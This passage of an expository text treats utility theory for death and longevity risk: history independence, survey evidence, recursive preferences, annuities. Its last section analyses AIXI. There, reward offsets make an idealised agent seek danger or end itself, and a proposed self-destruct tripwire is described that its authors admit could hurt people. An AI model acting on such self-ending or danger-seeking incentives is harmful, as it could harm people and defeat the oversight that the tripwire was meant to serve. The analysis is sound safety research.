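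The utility of death changes in the same way. For someone with accumulated utility x, dying now has utility φ(x), so a prospect that gives a probability p of surviving this year's hazard is worth

p · E[φ(x + Y)] + (1 − p) · φ(x).

A single number u(d) is still enough for one choice at one age, because x is then fixed. Over a lifetime, however, the utility of a death depends on the life it ends.

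### Which versions ignore the past

Only two shapes of φ keep history independence. To see this, suppose that an agent with accumulated utility x ranks every lottery over future utility just as it would with no past at all. Then φ(x + y) and φ(y) are both utility functions for the same ranking of lotteries, so they can differ only in their zero and unit:

φ(x + y) = a(x) + b(x) · φ(y),

where b(x) is positive. If we differentiate once and then again with respect to y, and divide the second result by the first, a(x) and b(x) disappear:

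φ″(x + y) / φ′(x + y) = φ″(y) / φ′(y).

This must hold for every x, so the ratio φ″/φ′ is constant. If the constant is zero, φ is linear. Otherwise φ is exponential, such as 1 − exp(−kx) for an agent averse to risk about lifetime utility.

The exponential works because exp(−k(x + Y)) = exp(−kx) · exp(−kY). The past multiplies the difference between any two options by the same positive factor, which is about 0.37 for Greta and 0.82 for Hugo when k = 0.02. The operation therefore changes Greta's score less than Hugo's, but neither factor can reverse the ranking. This explains how, as Bommier and Villeneuve remark, the value of an extra year can depend on past consumption even if preferences are history independent. Seen from the start of life, a year that follows many good years adds less to the score, but so does everything else the agent could get at that point.

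Discounting complicates this result. Suppose an agent applies the exponential φ with k = 0.02 to lifetime utility discounted at 3 per cent a year from birth. At the age of 50, the discount factor is about 0.22, so the agent treats risks to its future as if k were only 0.0045. Its past consumption still cancels out, but its preferences now depend on its age. If it restarted discounting at 50, it would behave at that age as if k were 0.02 again, and it might abandon an earlier plan. For φ to give preferences that are dynamically consistent and independent of both age and history, Bommier and Villeneuve therefore require it to be either linear, or exponential with no discounting. The next section discusses recursive utility, which offers further history-independent models.

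### Dangers avoided and years lived

History dependence does not itself violate the forward-looking condition, which concerns branches that can no longer occur. Suppose Greta uses the square root and survived a hazard when she was 30. Whether that hazard had a 20 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of killing her, she has had 50 good years, so her x is 50 and she accepts the operation.

Greta would also have planned to accept it before the hazard, because a risk of death common to every plan cancels out, as it did in the hazard tree. She is forward-looking and dynamically consistent, but not history independent. Ana, by contrast, chooses differently after a hazard even if everything she has actually lived through is the same.

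This verdict again depends on how we describe the outcomes. If an outcome lists only what happens after the age of 50, Greta and Hugo face the same decision tree. Someone who used the square root and could have had either past would violate Hammond's consistency in subtrees, because their choice in the same tree would depend on their past. Describing whole lives removes the violation, because the two trees then have different outcomes.

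Ana could also avoid a violation by redescribing her outcomes, but this would rule out some of the trees that Hammond's argument needs. A whole life describes only what happened, so it can be an outcome in any tree that starts early enough. But whole lives raise a milder version of the same problem. Once Greta is 50, every life she can still have begins with the same 50 years. A tree that offers her both her own past and Hugo's would have to start before either of them had lived those years. Independence across lives with different pasts therefore relies on choices that nobody makes, and a sceptic could accept it only for lives with a common past.

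Fear is an intermediate case. A patient who spent weeks dreading an operation experienced that dread, so it belongs in x. Someone who learns years later that a lift they were in nearly fell has no such experience to count. Machina's idea that an agent has already "consumed" a risk therefore has a plausible reading for dangers people were aware of. But the effect would usually be small. If an earlier scare reduced Greta's utility by half a year's worth, her x would be 49.5 and she would still choose the operation.

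### Evidence on attitudes to the length of life

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery may offer a longer life expectancy than radiotherapy and a better chance of living five years, but it can kill the patient immediately. According to Hammitt and Tunçel, 12 of the 14 patients were risk-averse about survival between 0 and 25 years, and the other two were risk-seeking for the first few years and risk-averse after that. When McNeil and colleagues combined these attitudes with survival data, radiotherapy was the better treatment for several patients. The sample is tiny, and the patients particularly disliked risking immediate death, so they may have been reacting more to the prospect of dying in surgery than to the spread of possible lifespans.

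Hammitt and Tunçel surveyed 1,246 French residents aged 20 to 69 over the internet, of whom 1,024 answered all the main questions. Respondents compared three programmes that would each add about a month to their life expectancy. The first lowered their risk of death only in the next ten years, the second by a constant amount in every decade, and the third in proportion to the risk they already faced. A woman in her thirties saw these reductions in deaths per 100,000:

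| Age | Existing risk | Next decade only | Constant | Proportional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40–49 | 909 | 220 | 69 | 8 |
| 50–59 | 2,279 | 0 | 69 | 19 |
| 60–69 | 4,332 | 0 | 69 | 36 |
| 70–79 | 9,087 | 0 | 69 | 76 |
| 80–89 | 27,176 | 0 | 69 | 227 |
| 90–99 | 72,274 | 0 | 69 | 605 |

The first programme makes an early death less likely, while the third mostly lengthens lives that are already long. Someone who is risk-averse about the length of life at every age should therefore rank the programmes in column order, someone risk-seeking should rank them in reverse, and someone risk-neutral should be indifferent between all three. Of the respondents, 14 per cent gave the risk-averse ranking, 16 per cent gave the risk-seeking one, and 23 per cent were indifferent. Another 31 per cent gave a consistent ranking that fitted none of these attitudes, and the remaining 15 per cent had intransitive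 preferences.

Most people seem to have understood the task. Their preferences were transitive in 85 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 48 per cent expected if they had answered at random. When a further question offered a version of one programme with the benefit delayed by 10 or 20 years, 77 per cent of the risk-averse respondents preferred the original and 81 per cent of the risk-seeking ones preferred the delayed version. But many of the indifferent respondents probably rushed. They took a median of about 8 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for the whole sample, although they also had fewer questions to answer. And of the 448 people who preferred the constant reduction to the one limited to the next decade, 67 kept choosing it even when it no longer added anything to their life expectancy.

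Hammitt and Tunçel also report several earlier surveys. The table leaves a cell empty where they give no separate figure.

| Survey | Respondents | Averse | Neutral | Risk-seeking | No single attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pliskin and colleagues (1980), Harvard health-policy faculty | 10 | 20% | 40% | 40% | |
| Corso and Hammitt (2001), four questions | 865 | 14% | | 11% | 75% |
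| Corso and Hammitt (2001), five questions | 610 | 13% | | 9% | 78% |
| Nielsen and colleagues (2010), Newcastle | 129 | 22% | 6% | 23% | 48% |
| Hammitt and Tunçel | 1,024 | 14% | 23% | 16% | 47% |

Nielsen and colleagues used the same three kinds of programme in their survey, with a gain of six months, and interviewed people in person in small groups. A much smaller share of the answers were indifferent, which supports the suspicion that some of the French respondents were simply in a hurry.

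Delprat, Leroux and Michaud (2015), in *Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk*, found that roughly 75 per cent of respondents from the RAND American Life Panel were not neutral towards longevity risk. People in richer households were more often risk averse, and attitudes didn't vary detectably with age or education. The French results differ. Among respondents whose answers fitted a standard utility function, risk aversion decreased with income and increased with age.

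These surveys are strong evidence against assuming that everyone is indifferent to risk about the length of life. They are weaker evidence for Bommier's model, because an agent in Yaari's model who discounts future years would also give the risk-averse answers. Neither model easily explains the risk-seeking respondents. Yaari's can do so only if people give more weight to later years than to earlier ones, and Bommier's only if φ is convex.

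The answers also give little support to the exponential, the only curved φ that keeps history independence. To measure how strong each preference was, Hammitt and Tunçel reduced the benefit of the respondent's preferred programme until the respondent switched. Only 57 of the 146 risk-averse respondents gave answers that fitted an exponential. A power function, which would make preferences depend on the past, fitted only 60.

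### When mortality changes

In Bommier's model, the risk of death makes an agent impatient even though it has no time preference. Suppose the agent is sure to live through the first part of its life, which has utility u₁, and has probability π of living through the second, which has utility u₂. Its expected value is

(1 − π)φ(u₁) + πφ(u₁ + u₂).

An extra unit of utility in the first part counts whether or not the agent lives on, while a unit in the second part counts only if it does. For small amounts, one unit in the first part is worth

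1 + [(1 − π)/π] · [φ′(u₁)/φ′(u₁ + u₂)]

units in the second. If φ is a straight line, this is 1/π, the same as in Yaari's model without time preference. If φ is concave, it is larger, because enjoying more early on makes an early death less of a disaster. With φ(x) = 1 − exp(−0.02x) and a utility of 1 per year, the value of an early unit is:

| Chance of reaching the second part | Length of the second part | Linear φ | Exponential φ |
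| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 years | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 30 years | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 30 years | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| 0.8 | 40 years | 1.25 | 1.56 |

A lower risk of dying soon makes the agent more patient, but a longer life after that makes it less patient, because it has more to lose by dying early. In Yaari's model, by contrast, the discount rate at each age is the rate of time preference plus the mortality rate at that age, and mortality at later ages has no effect on it.

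These differences appear only when mortality changes or varies between people. Bommier proves that if everyone faces the same risks of death, his model can match, as closely as desired, any predictions about saving that Yaari's model makes with non-negative time preference. Data on how people save under a single set of mortality rates therefore can't show that Yaari's model is better.

To show how much the choice of model could matter, he imagines 30-year-olds who discounted the future at 4 per cent a year under the US mortality rates of 1937, and recalculates their discount rate with the lower mortality of 1960. In Yaari's model it falls only to about 3.75 per cent, because almost all of the original 4 per cent was time preference. It falls to about 2.26 per cent with an exponential φ and to about 2.07 per cent with a power function. After 1960 the rate in the exponential version rises slightly,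 because mortality at 30 had little further to fall while life expectancy kept rising.

More patient people save more. In another of Bommier's calculations, a worker earns $20,000 a year from age 20 to 60 and nothing afterwards. Replacing the mortality rates of 1950 with those of 2000 raises the worker's wealth at retirement by 14 per cent in Yaari's model, since retirement lasts longer, and by 26 per cent with an exponential φ. For a whole economy, the change in mortality between 1900 and 2000 lowers the interest rate by 0.79 percentage points in Yaari's model and by 2.33 in Bommier's. One historical series shows the rate falling by about 3.5 percentage points per century and another by about 1.6, but both are too noisy to show which model fits better.

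The models also differ on whose lives are most worth protecting. If both give the same value of a statistical life at age 40, Yaari's gives a value around age 80 that is 3.4 times Bommier's. An agent that is risk-averse about lifetime utility cares most about avoiding an early death, so it would spend relatively more on preventing accidents among the young and less on treating heart disease in old age.

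Some evidence on impatience fits Bommier's model. He cites two American studies, Lawrance (1991) and Warner and Pleeter (2001), which found higher discount rates among groups with higher mortality, such as people with less education. Discount rates differed much more than mortality did, which Yaari's model can't explain unless time preference also varies between the groups. It may well vary. Bommier himself mentions poor health as a possible cause, and people with little money may also have good reasons to want it sooner.

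Wages for dangerous jobs offer another test, because the extra pay workers accept for a risk of death varies with age. Bommier and Villeneuve (2004), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, an earlier version of their 2008 paper, fitted both models to such data. Yaari's model fitted best with a rate of time preference of −8 per cent a year, which would mean that people care far more about the distant future than about the present. When they required an average discount rate of 5 per cent, Yaari's model explained 49 per cent of the variation with age, while the exponential version of Bommier's model explained 96 per cent. The difference is large, but it comes from one set of estimates in which the extra pay falls quickly at older ages. Bommier and Villeneuve acknowledge in the later version that other studies find a much weaker decline.

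## Models that separate attitudes to risk and to time

In Yaari's model, the shape of u determines both how much an agent dislikes gambling over its consumption and how much it dislikes consuming more in some years than in others. These are different attitudes, and someone who hates gambling may not mind a few lean years followed by some good ones. Economists use the elasticity of intertemporal substitution to measure how readily an agent shifts consumption between years when the return to saving changes. If u(c) = c^(1−σ)/(1−σ), this elasticity is 1/σ, and in Yaari's model the same σ also measures aversion to risk.

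Bommier's function φ separates attitudes to risk and to time, but with discounting it makes an agent's preferences depend on its age. Recursive utility separates the two attitudes without this age dependence, but it does not satisfy the outcome-only condition.

### Today's utility and tomorrow's value

A recursive model has three parts: the utility of consumption today, a certainty equivalent of the uncertain value of tomorrow, and an aggregator that combines them. With a weighted average as the aggregator,

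V_t = (1 − β)u(c_t) + β · φ⁻¹(E[φ(V_{t+1})]).

The certainty equivalent, φ⁻¹(E[φ(V_{t+1})]), is the sure value that the agent finds as good as its gamble over tomorrow's values. If φ is the square root and tomorrow's value is equally likely to be 0 or 16, the average square root is 2 and the certainty equivalent is 4, half the average value of 8. If φ is a straight line, the certainty equivalent equals the average value, and the model reduces to the additive model.

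We calculate V by working backwards from the ends of the tree. The value at each node doesn't depend on what happened earlier or what might have happened on another branch, so the agent is forward-looking and its preferences are history independent. It is also dynamically consistent, because raising the value of any later node it might reach raises the value of the plan today.

### Finding out early

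Suppose β is 1/2 and φ is again the square root. A coin toss determines whether the agent's life from year 2 onwards has value 0 or 16, and year 1 has utility 2 either way. The agent can learn the result at the start of year 2 or a year earlier, but can't use the information for anything.

| When the agent learns the result | Value at the start of year 1 | Certainty equivalent in year 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
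| Start of year 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Start of year 1 | 1 or 9 | 4 |

If the news comes late, the agent first values the gamble between 0 and 16 at 4, so year 1 is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. If it comes early, year 1 is worth either 1 or 9. The average of their square roots is 2, and squaring this gives a value of 4. The agent therefore prefers to know early, although each stream of consumption has the same probability in both cases. This preference violates the outcome-only condition, which Carla also gives up.

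David Kreps and Evan Porteus found a general test in 1978, which Bommier and colleagues apply to models of saving. Define

g(x) = φ((1 − β)u(c) + βφ⁻¹(x)).

The agent prefers early news if g is convex for every level of consumption, and late news if g is concave. In the example, g(x) = √(1 + x²/2), which is convex.

### Two axioms that leave only expected utility

Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework with an Application to Consumption-Savings*, explain why at least one condition must be dropped. Their first main axiom, recursivity, applies to two plans with the same consumption today. If the agent will prefer the continuation of one plan however next year turns out, it must prefer that plan now. Next year's preferences do not depend on past consumption or on what else might have happened, so recursivity combines dynamic consistency with history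 independence and the forward-looking condition.

Their other main axiom, ordinal dominance, requires the agent to rank one plan at least as high as another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of lifetime utility. Two plans with the same probability distribution of lifetime utility are then equally good, regardless of when the agent learns what it will get. Chew and Epstein compare this to the reduction of compound lotteries.

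They also assume that the agent ranks riskless consumption streams by a discounted sum of utilities, and that multiplying all consumption by the same factor leaves its ranking unchanged. Together with some technical axioms about completeness and continuity, these assumptions leave only discounted expected utility, in which a single number again measures attitudes to both risk and time. The result closely resembles Karni and Schmeidler's theorem, with lifetime utility in place of final outcomes.

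Chew and Epstein weaken recursivity, requiring it only when next year's consumption is certain. This allows Yaari's rule, for example, which gives the worse of two outcomes more weight than its probability. In the hazard tree, suppose death is worth 0, the modest outcome 0.6 and the good outcome 1, and a probability q of death gets weight √q. Before the hazard, the safe plan scores (1 − √0.2) × 0.6 = 0.33 and the risky plan scores 1 − √0.4 = 0.37. After the hazard, the safe option scores 0.6 and the risky one 1 − √0.25 = 0.5. The agent therefore switches from risky to safe, as Ben does. Chew and Epstein deal with such reversals by treating the agent as sophisticated, so that it chooses today's consumption in light of what it will do later.

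In a separate paper, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin built on Kreps and Porteus, but kept recursivity and gave up ordinal dominance instead. Philippe Weil developed the same kind of preferences, which economists now use widely in models of saving.

### A death that is infinitely good

With a probability of survival π, the Epstein–Zin–Weil recursion is

V_t = [(1 − β)c_t^(1−σ) + β · M_t^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ)),

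where M is the certainty equivalent of next year:

M_t = [π_t · E(V_{t+1}^(1−γ)) + (1 − π_t) · u(d)^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ)).

Here γ measures aversion to risk and 1/σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the two parameters are equal, the model is additive.

Economists who study household finance usually assume that γ is above 1. They also drop the term for death, because the ranking of plans then doesn't change when all consumption is multiplied by the same factor. This property, called homotheticity, makes the model much easier to solve. But dropping the term amounts to a claim about u(d). With γ = 2 and a known value of V next year,

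M = 1 / [π/V + (1 − π)/u(d)].

The last term disappears only if u(d) is infinite. Death is then better than any life, and the agent gains from every increase in its risk of dying. For example, let β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, let consumption today be 1, and let next year's value be 1 if the agent survives:

| Chance of survival | Certainty equivalent of next year | Value today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
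| 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.25 |

Bommier and colleagues find this assumption in work by Gomes and Michaelides, among many others. It might seem harmless in a model where nobody can affect their own survival, but it changes how much agents save. Without the term for death, the weight on next year is

β · π^((1−σ)/(1−γ)).

With σ = 2 and π = 0.81, the effective discount factor is 0.81β when γ = 2, as in the additive model, but about 0.95β when γ = 5. The more risk-averse agent saves as though it had a better chance of living, because a long life is the bad outcome for this agent and saving makes it less bad.

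Some of these models include a bequest, which gives death a finite value. Survival is then better than death only if the weight on bequests is large enough. Bommier and colleagues infer from the published results of Gomes and Michaelides, and of Inkmann and colleagues, that this condition fails in at least some of those studies' simulations. Even when the condition holds, if γ is above 1, caring more about one's heirs makes dying worse, although one would expect it to make dying less bad.

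### Putting death at zero

Hugonnier and colleagues (2013) and Córdoba and Ripoll (2017) assumed that γ is below 1 and u(d) is 0, which makes life better than death. The term for death again disappears, and survival now raises welfare. With γ = 0.5, the certainty equivalent of a chance π of a life worth V is π²V.

The difficulty comes from the attitude to time. Bommier and colleagues regard an elasticity of substitution below one as the relevant case in most of the literature, and σ is then above 1. Let σ = 2. If next year's value is known apart from the risk of death, the recursion becomes

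1/V_t = (1 − β)/c_t + (β/π_t²)/V_{t+1}.

A lower chance of survival increases the weight on next year. Suppose the agent is certain to die by the age of 100. At 99, next year's value is 0, so the right-hand side is infinite and V is 0 whatever the agent consumes. The same then holds at every earlier age.

A modeller could avoid this by letting consumption alone determine the value of the last possible year. But if β = 0.96, the weight β/π² exceeds 1 once the annual risk of death passes about 2 per cent, so each year after that counts for more than the one before it. The risks in Hammitt and Tunçel's French survey imply about 3 per cent a year for women in their eighties. The agent therefore consumes very little early in life to pay for enormous consumption in extreme old age.

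*A Comment on Two Recent Contributions on the Value of Life* (2016) states the general result that when the elasticity is below one and mortality is realistic, the only solution gives every life a utility of zero. Other solutions may exist only if mortality stays low at every age, and Hugonnier and colleagues assume that the risk of death never rises much. Córdoba and Ripoll instead multiply the consumption term by an index of health that falls with age. This avoids a negative value of life and can produce sensible patterns of consumption, but when the elasticity is below one, better health lowers welfare.

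### Choices that are worse in every case

Bommier and colleagues also object that Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences violate monotonicity unless the elasticity of substitution is one or the model is additive. A violation means an agent may choose one option when another would be better in every case. This objection would remain even if everyone agreed on u(d).

In their first example, someone is deciding how much to spend on reducing her risk of death. She doesn't know whether she is healthy or sick, and the effect of the spending depends on which she is. They prove that she may choose an amount that she would reject in both conditions.

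As an invented example, let β = 0.5, σ = 0.5, γ = 0.75 and u(d) = 0, and let her consume 4 in the second period if she lives. Her recursion then ranks options by √c + π², where c is consumption now and π is her chance of survival. A treatment lowers c from 1 to 0.64 and raises π from 0.9 to 1 if she is healthy, or from 0.1 to 0.4 if she is sick. She thinks she is equally likely to be healthy or sick, so by her estimate the treatment raises π from 0.5 to 0.7.

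| What she knows | Score without treatment | Score with treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She is healthy | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| She is sick | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Neither | 1.25 | 1.29 |

She would refuse the treatment if she knew she was healthy or knew she was sick, but she buys it because she doesn't know which.

In the other, simpler example, an agent has wealth of 180, no other income, and a given chance of living for a second period. Savings earn 25 per cent, and death has a value of zero. Let σ = 2, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.8.

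| Chance of survival | Saved | Consumed now | Consumed later, if alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 160 | 20 | 200 |

If the agent knew it would live, it would save 80, and if it knew it would die, it would save nothing. Saving 160 is worse than saving 80 in both cases. As the chance of survival approaches zero, the agent saves almost everything for a period it will almost certainly not see. (Bommier and colleagues print a slightly wrong formula for the amount that equalises consumption, but the correct amount supports the same conclusion.)

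The saving example is a severe objection, but it applies only to agents whose γ and elasticity are both below 1. The treatment example is more general, though a defender could argue that the patient isn't in the same position as one who knows her condition, and that an agent that cares when it learns things might reasonably choose differently in ignorance. But other recursive agents care about the timing of news and never make choices of this kind, so caring about timing can't fully justify them.

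### Risk-sensitive preferences

According to Bommier and colleagues, a theorem in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* by Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017) leaves only one suitable class among the recursive models of Kreps and Porteus. If the model is to be monotone and also separate the two attitudes, the preferences must be "risk-sensitive", a form that Hansen and Sargent introduced in 1995. Setting u(d) = 0, the recursion is

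V_t = (1 − β)u(c_t) − (β/k) · log(π_t · E[e^(−kV_{t+1})] + 1 − π_t).

A larger k means more risk aversion, and the model becomes additive as k approaches zero. Suppose next year is worth 1 if the agent lives and k is 0.693, so that e^(−k) is one half. An 81 per cent chance of living then has a certainty equivalent of 0.75, compared with 0.81 for an additive agent and 1.23 for the agent in the earlier example, for whom death was infinitely good.

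The model is monotone because we can move today's utility inside the expectation. Minimising the expected value of

e^(−(k/β)[(1−β)u(c_t) + βV_{t+1}])

gives the same choices as maximising V. The agent therefore adds today's utility to next year's value in each possible case before it weighs the cases against each other. A plan that gives a higher total in every case must come out ahead. In the treatment example, by contrast, the patient averages her chances of survival before she combines them with consumption.

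Risk-sensitive agents with a positive k still prefer early news, so they don't satisfy the outcome-only condition. The preference weakens as β approaches 1. Without discounting, and with u(c) in place of (1 − β)u(c), the recursion becomes the exponential φ of the previous section applied to the sum of yearly utilities. The timing of news then no longer matters. With discounting, that exponential made the agent's attitude to risk depend on its age. The risk-sensitive recursion avoids this by keeping k the same at every age, but it makes the agent care about when it gets news.

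### Why so few people buy annuities

An annuity pays an income for as long as its holder lives. In Yaari's model, people who don't know how long they will live should put much or all of their wealth into annuities, which pay more than bonds because those who die early receive nothing further. But few people buy them, which economists call the annuity puzzle. Bommier and colleagues cite estimates that 3.6 to 5 per cent of single retirees in the United States hold one.

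Risk aversion seems at first to make the puzzle worse, since an annuity insures people against outliving their savings. Whether it does depends on which outcome the agent regards as bad. Take a 0.9 chance of survival, and suppose that the values of living and dying differ by 1/k. When a risk-sensitive agent weighs a small gain in utility after death against the same gain in life, the share of the weight on death is:

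| Agent | Weight on death |
| --- | --- |
| Additive | 10% |
| Risk-sensitive, life better than death | 23% |
| Risk-sensitive, death better than life | 4% |

Bommier and colleagues prove that the effects of risk aversion reverse in the same way in a two-period model. If life is better than death, a more risk-averse agent buys fewer annuities and more bonds, which its heirs can inherit. It also consumes more now and saves less overall, so that it loses less if it dies early. If death is better than life, all these effects reverse. They use this reversal to explain why earlier studies found that risk aversion increases saving, annuity purchases and investment in shares.

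They then build a larger model of Americans who start work at 20, retire at 65 and live to 100 at most. Earnings and share prices are uncertain, annuities cost 10 per cent more than their fair price, and investing in shares requires a one-off payment. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5. They choose four parameters to match a value of a statistical life of $10 million at age 45 and, at age 65, average wealth of $366,000, with 5 per cent of people holding annuities and 50 per cent holding shares.

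The fitted value of k is 0.867. The paper illustrates how much risk aversion this implies with the example of a 65-year-old who is offered an operation with a 5 per cent risk of immediate death. She would accept only if it added more than 12 months to her life expectancy, counting the risk of the operation. With k = 0 and everything else unchanged, four months would be enough.

| | Risk-sensitive | Same agent with k = 0 | Additive model fitted separately |
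| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount factor β | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.953 |
| Annuity price above fair value | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| People who buy an annuity | 5% | 33% | 5% |

Compared with the same agent without risk aversion, the risk-sensitive one also saves less, is less likely to own shares, and would pay more at every age to reduce its risk of death. In these simulations, the risk of death has a larger effect on saving than uncertain earnings, which should push a risk-averse agent to save more. The effects on saving, shares and annuities have the same directions in the revised abstract of December 2020 and in a University of Lausanne seminar abstract (UNIL, 2024).

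Bommier and colleagues fitted the model to the 5 per cent of people who hold annuities, so matching that figure is not evidence for the model. The markups are better evidence, because the risk-sensitive model needs only 10 per cent, a figure taken from earlier research, while the additive one needs 23 per cent. But the explanation relies partly on people wanting to leave money to heirs, and the target for wealth comes from single people without children. They may care about other heirs, but they seem a poor group on which to test that explanation. The payment needed to invest in shares is also very large, at 170 per cent of average annual income.

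The fitted utility function is 4.57 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a fraction of average earnings of $46,640. Like the earlier functions of this form, it makes life worse than death at low consumption, here below about $10,200 a year. The public pension in the model is well above this level, but the model still shouldn't be used to value the lives of the very poor, even though it assigns the value of a statistical life carefully for average earners.

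Changing the value of a statistical life from $10 million to $7.5 million or $12.5 million barely changes how the agents save. As this value grows while aversion to risk about the length of life stays fixed, the model approaches an additive one whose discount factor varies with age. With data on saving alone, it would therefore be hard to distinguish risk-sensitive people from people whose impatience changes with age.

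### Keeping Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences

Pashchenko and Porapakkarm show that economists can make life valuable without leaving the Epstein–Zin–Weil family. They give death a finite utility that depends on the bequest, and they add a benefit of being alive that doesn't depend on consumption. In the earlier example with γ = 2, if u(d) is 0.5 instead of infinite, an 81 per cent chance of a life worth 1 has a certainty equivalent of 0.84, so the agent prefers to live. The modeller still has to choose u(d) with care, because at u(d) = 0 any risk of death would make the certainty equivalent zero, and a one-in-a-million risk would be as bad as certain death.

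In this model, a larger benefit of being alive reduces the demand for annuities if γ is greater than σ, and increases it if γ is smaller. A larger benefit widens the gap between living and dying, and annuities widen it further because they pay only the living. An agent that mainly dislikes risk therefore buys fewer annuities. But a larger benefit also widens the gap between this year's utility and the value of future years. An agent that mainly dislikes differences over time can reduce this gap with annuities that pay out for a single year. Such an agent may even pay less for survival as life gets better, which seems implausible.

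With γ = 4 and σ = 1.5, demand for annuities almost disappears even when the value of a statistical life is fairly low. This weakens one argument for risk-sensitive preferences. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm's general result implies low demand under both Epstein–Zin–Weil and risk-sensitive preferences, once life is better than death and the agent dislikes risk more than variation over time. The case for risk-sensitive preferences therefore rests mainly on monotonicity. Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences can lead to dominated choices in the parameter range that includes γ = 4 and σ = 1.5.

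Pashchenko and Porapakkarm also treat the low demand for annuities as evidence that people prefer early news, because γ above σ implies both. Laboratory experiments and estimates from consumption data support the same conclusion, but many people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid the genetic test, and some people avoid HIV tests. The inference from annuities is weak because bequests, public pensions and the high price of annuities could all explain the low demand.

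*Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life. Theory and Application to Epidemics* (2024), a working paper from Bommier's group at ETH Zurich, finds that when agents can affect how long they live, homothetic preferences require an elasticity of substitution above one and risk aversion below one. Economists who want a low elasticity would therefore have to give up the convenience of a homothetic model. Ordinal dominance, which the paper describes as a simple form of monotonicity, supports using risk-sensitive preferences instead.

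Homothetic Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences remain in use. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, study people whose discounting leads them to abandon their plans. Those who foresee this save a larger share of their wealth than those who don't if the elasticity of substitution is below one, and a smaller share if it is above one. In an extension with Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences and risky investments, the elasticity, not risk aversion, determines which group saves more. Beliefs about survival affect these agents through their discount factors, and the extension adds risk to the returns on their savings. The problem of an infinitely good death need not arise when only returns are risky, but Bommier and colleagues note that dominated choices can occur even in models without a risk of death.

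## Artificial agents that can be ended or shut down

A person has some attitude to death, even if nobody can measure it precisely. The designer of an artificial agent can accidentally set the utility of the agent's ending, just by choosing which numbers to use as rewards.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI is a mathematical model of general intelligence that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It is an idealised learning agent that no real computer could run. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It predicts percepts by combining hypotheses written as computer programs, giving more weight to simpler ones, and it acts to get as much discounted reward as it can.

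Some of these programs stop producing predictions at some point, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. The probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the probability of death. If ν(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after history h and action a, the probability of death at that step is

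L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over all possible percepts. This is a natural reading because AIXI needs a new percept before it can choose another action. If none arrives, it never acts again.

The value of a plan is the sum of its discounted future rewards, each multiplied by the probability of receiving it, so the missing probability adds nothing. Martin and colleagues prove that the value stays the same if we assign the missing probability to entering a permanent state with reward 0. AIXI therefore behaves as though u(d) = 0, although this value is not part of its design.

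If no reward is negative, an agent that knows the true probabilities never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once, provided some other action has a value greater than 0. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example that shows how much depends on the rewards. A safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time it kills the agent before the reward arrives. A reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ. The expected total weighted reward is 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1 for always choosing the safe action and 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3 for always choosing the risky one.

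Suppose we also let the agent end itself for certain, which is worth 0, and add a constant to both rewards:

| Constant added | Rewards (safe, risky) | Value of the safe action | Value of the risky action | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.67 | Safe |
| −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.33 | Risky |
| −3 | −2, −1 | −2 | −0.33 | End itself |

If we add 3 to every reward in the last row, an agent that ends itself at once becomes one that avoids all danger, because only survivors collect the extra reward. The same was true of the constant utility of being alive in an earlier section. The designer can prevent this by including an explicit death state and adding 3 to its reward too.

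Martin and colleagues suggest using this effect as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of making itself even more intelligent. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous. It would have no reason to choose a harmless way of ending itself over a quicker one that hurt people.

### What a survivor learns

AIXI doesn't know the true probabilities, so it has to estimate its risk of death from experience. Suppose a simpler agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, every step carries a 10 per cent risk of death, and under the second, there is no risk. After surviving 10 steps, the agent gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.26, and after 50 steps, 0.005. Its estimate of the risk in the next step falls from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent and then to 0.05 per cent.

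An agent can't learn from its own death, which is the only event that would decisively show that its environment is dangerous. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's confidence in the true, dangerous environment never rises relative to its confidence in a safe version of the same environment. In the limit, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero.

If the true risk stays at 10 per cent, every agent eventually dies, so none reaches this limit. But the roughly 1 in 200 agents that survive 50 steps will already be badly overconfident. The result covers only dangers the agent has faced. An agent that always avoids a cliff gets no evidence that jumping off is safe, so it can keep believing that the fall would kill it.

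After surviving a hazard, AIXI may therefore accept a risk that it would have refused before, much as Ana does in the hazard tree. AIXI does so because its beliefs have changed, which the forward-looking condition allows. Ana already knows all the probabilities, so surviving doesn't change her beliefs about them.

### Ignorance instead of death

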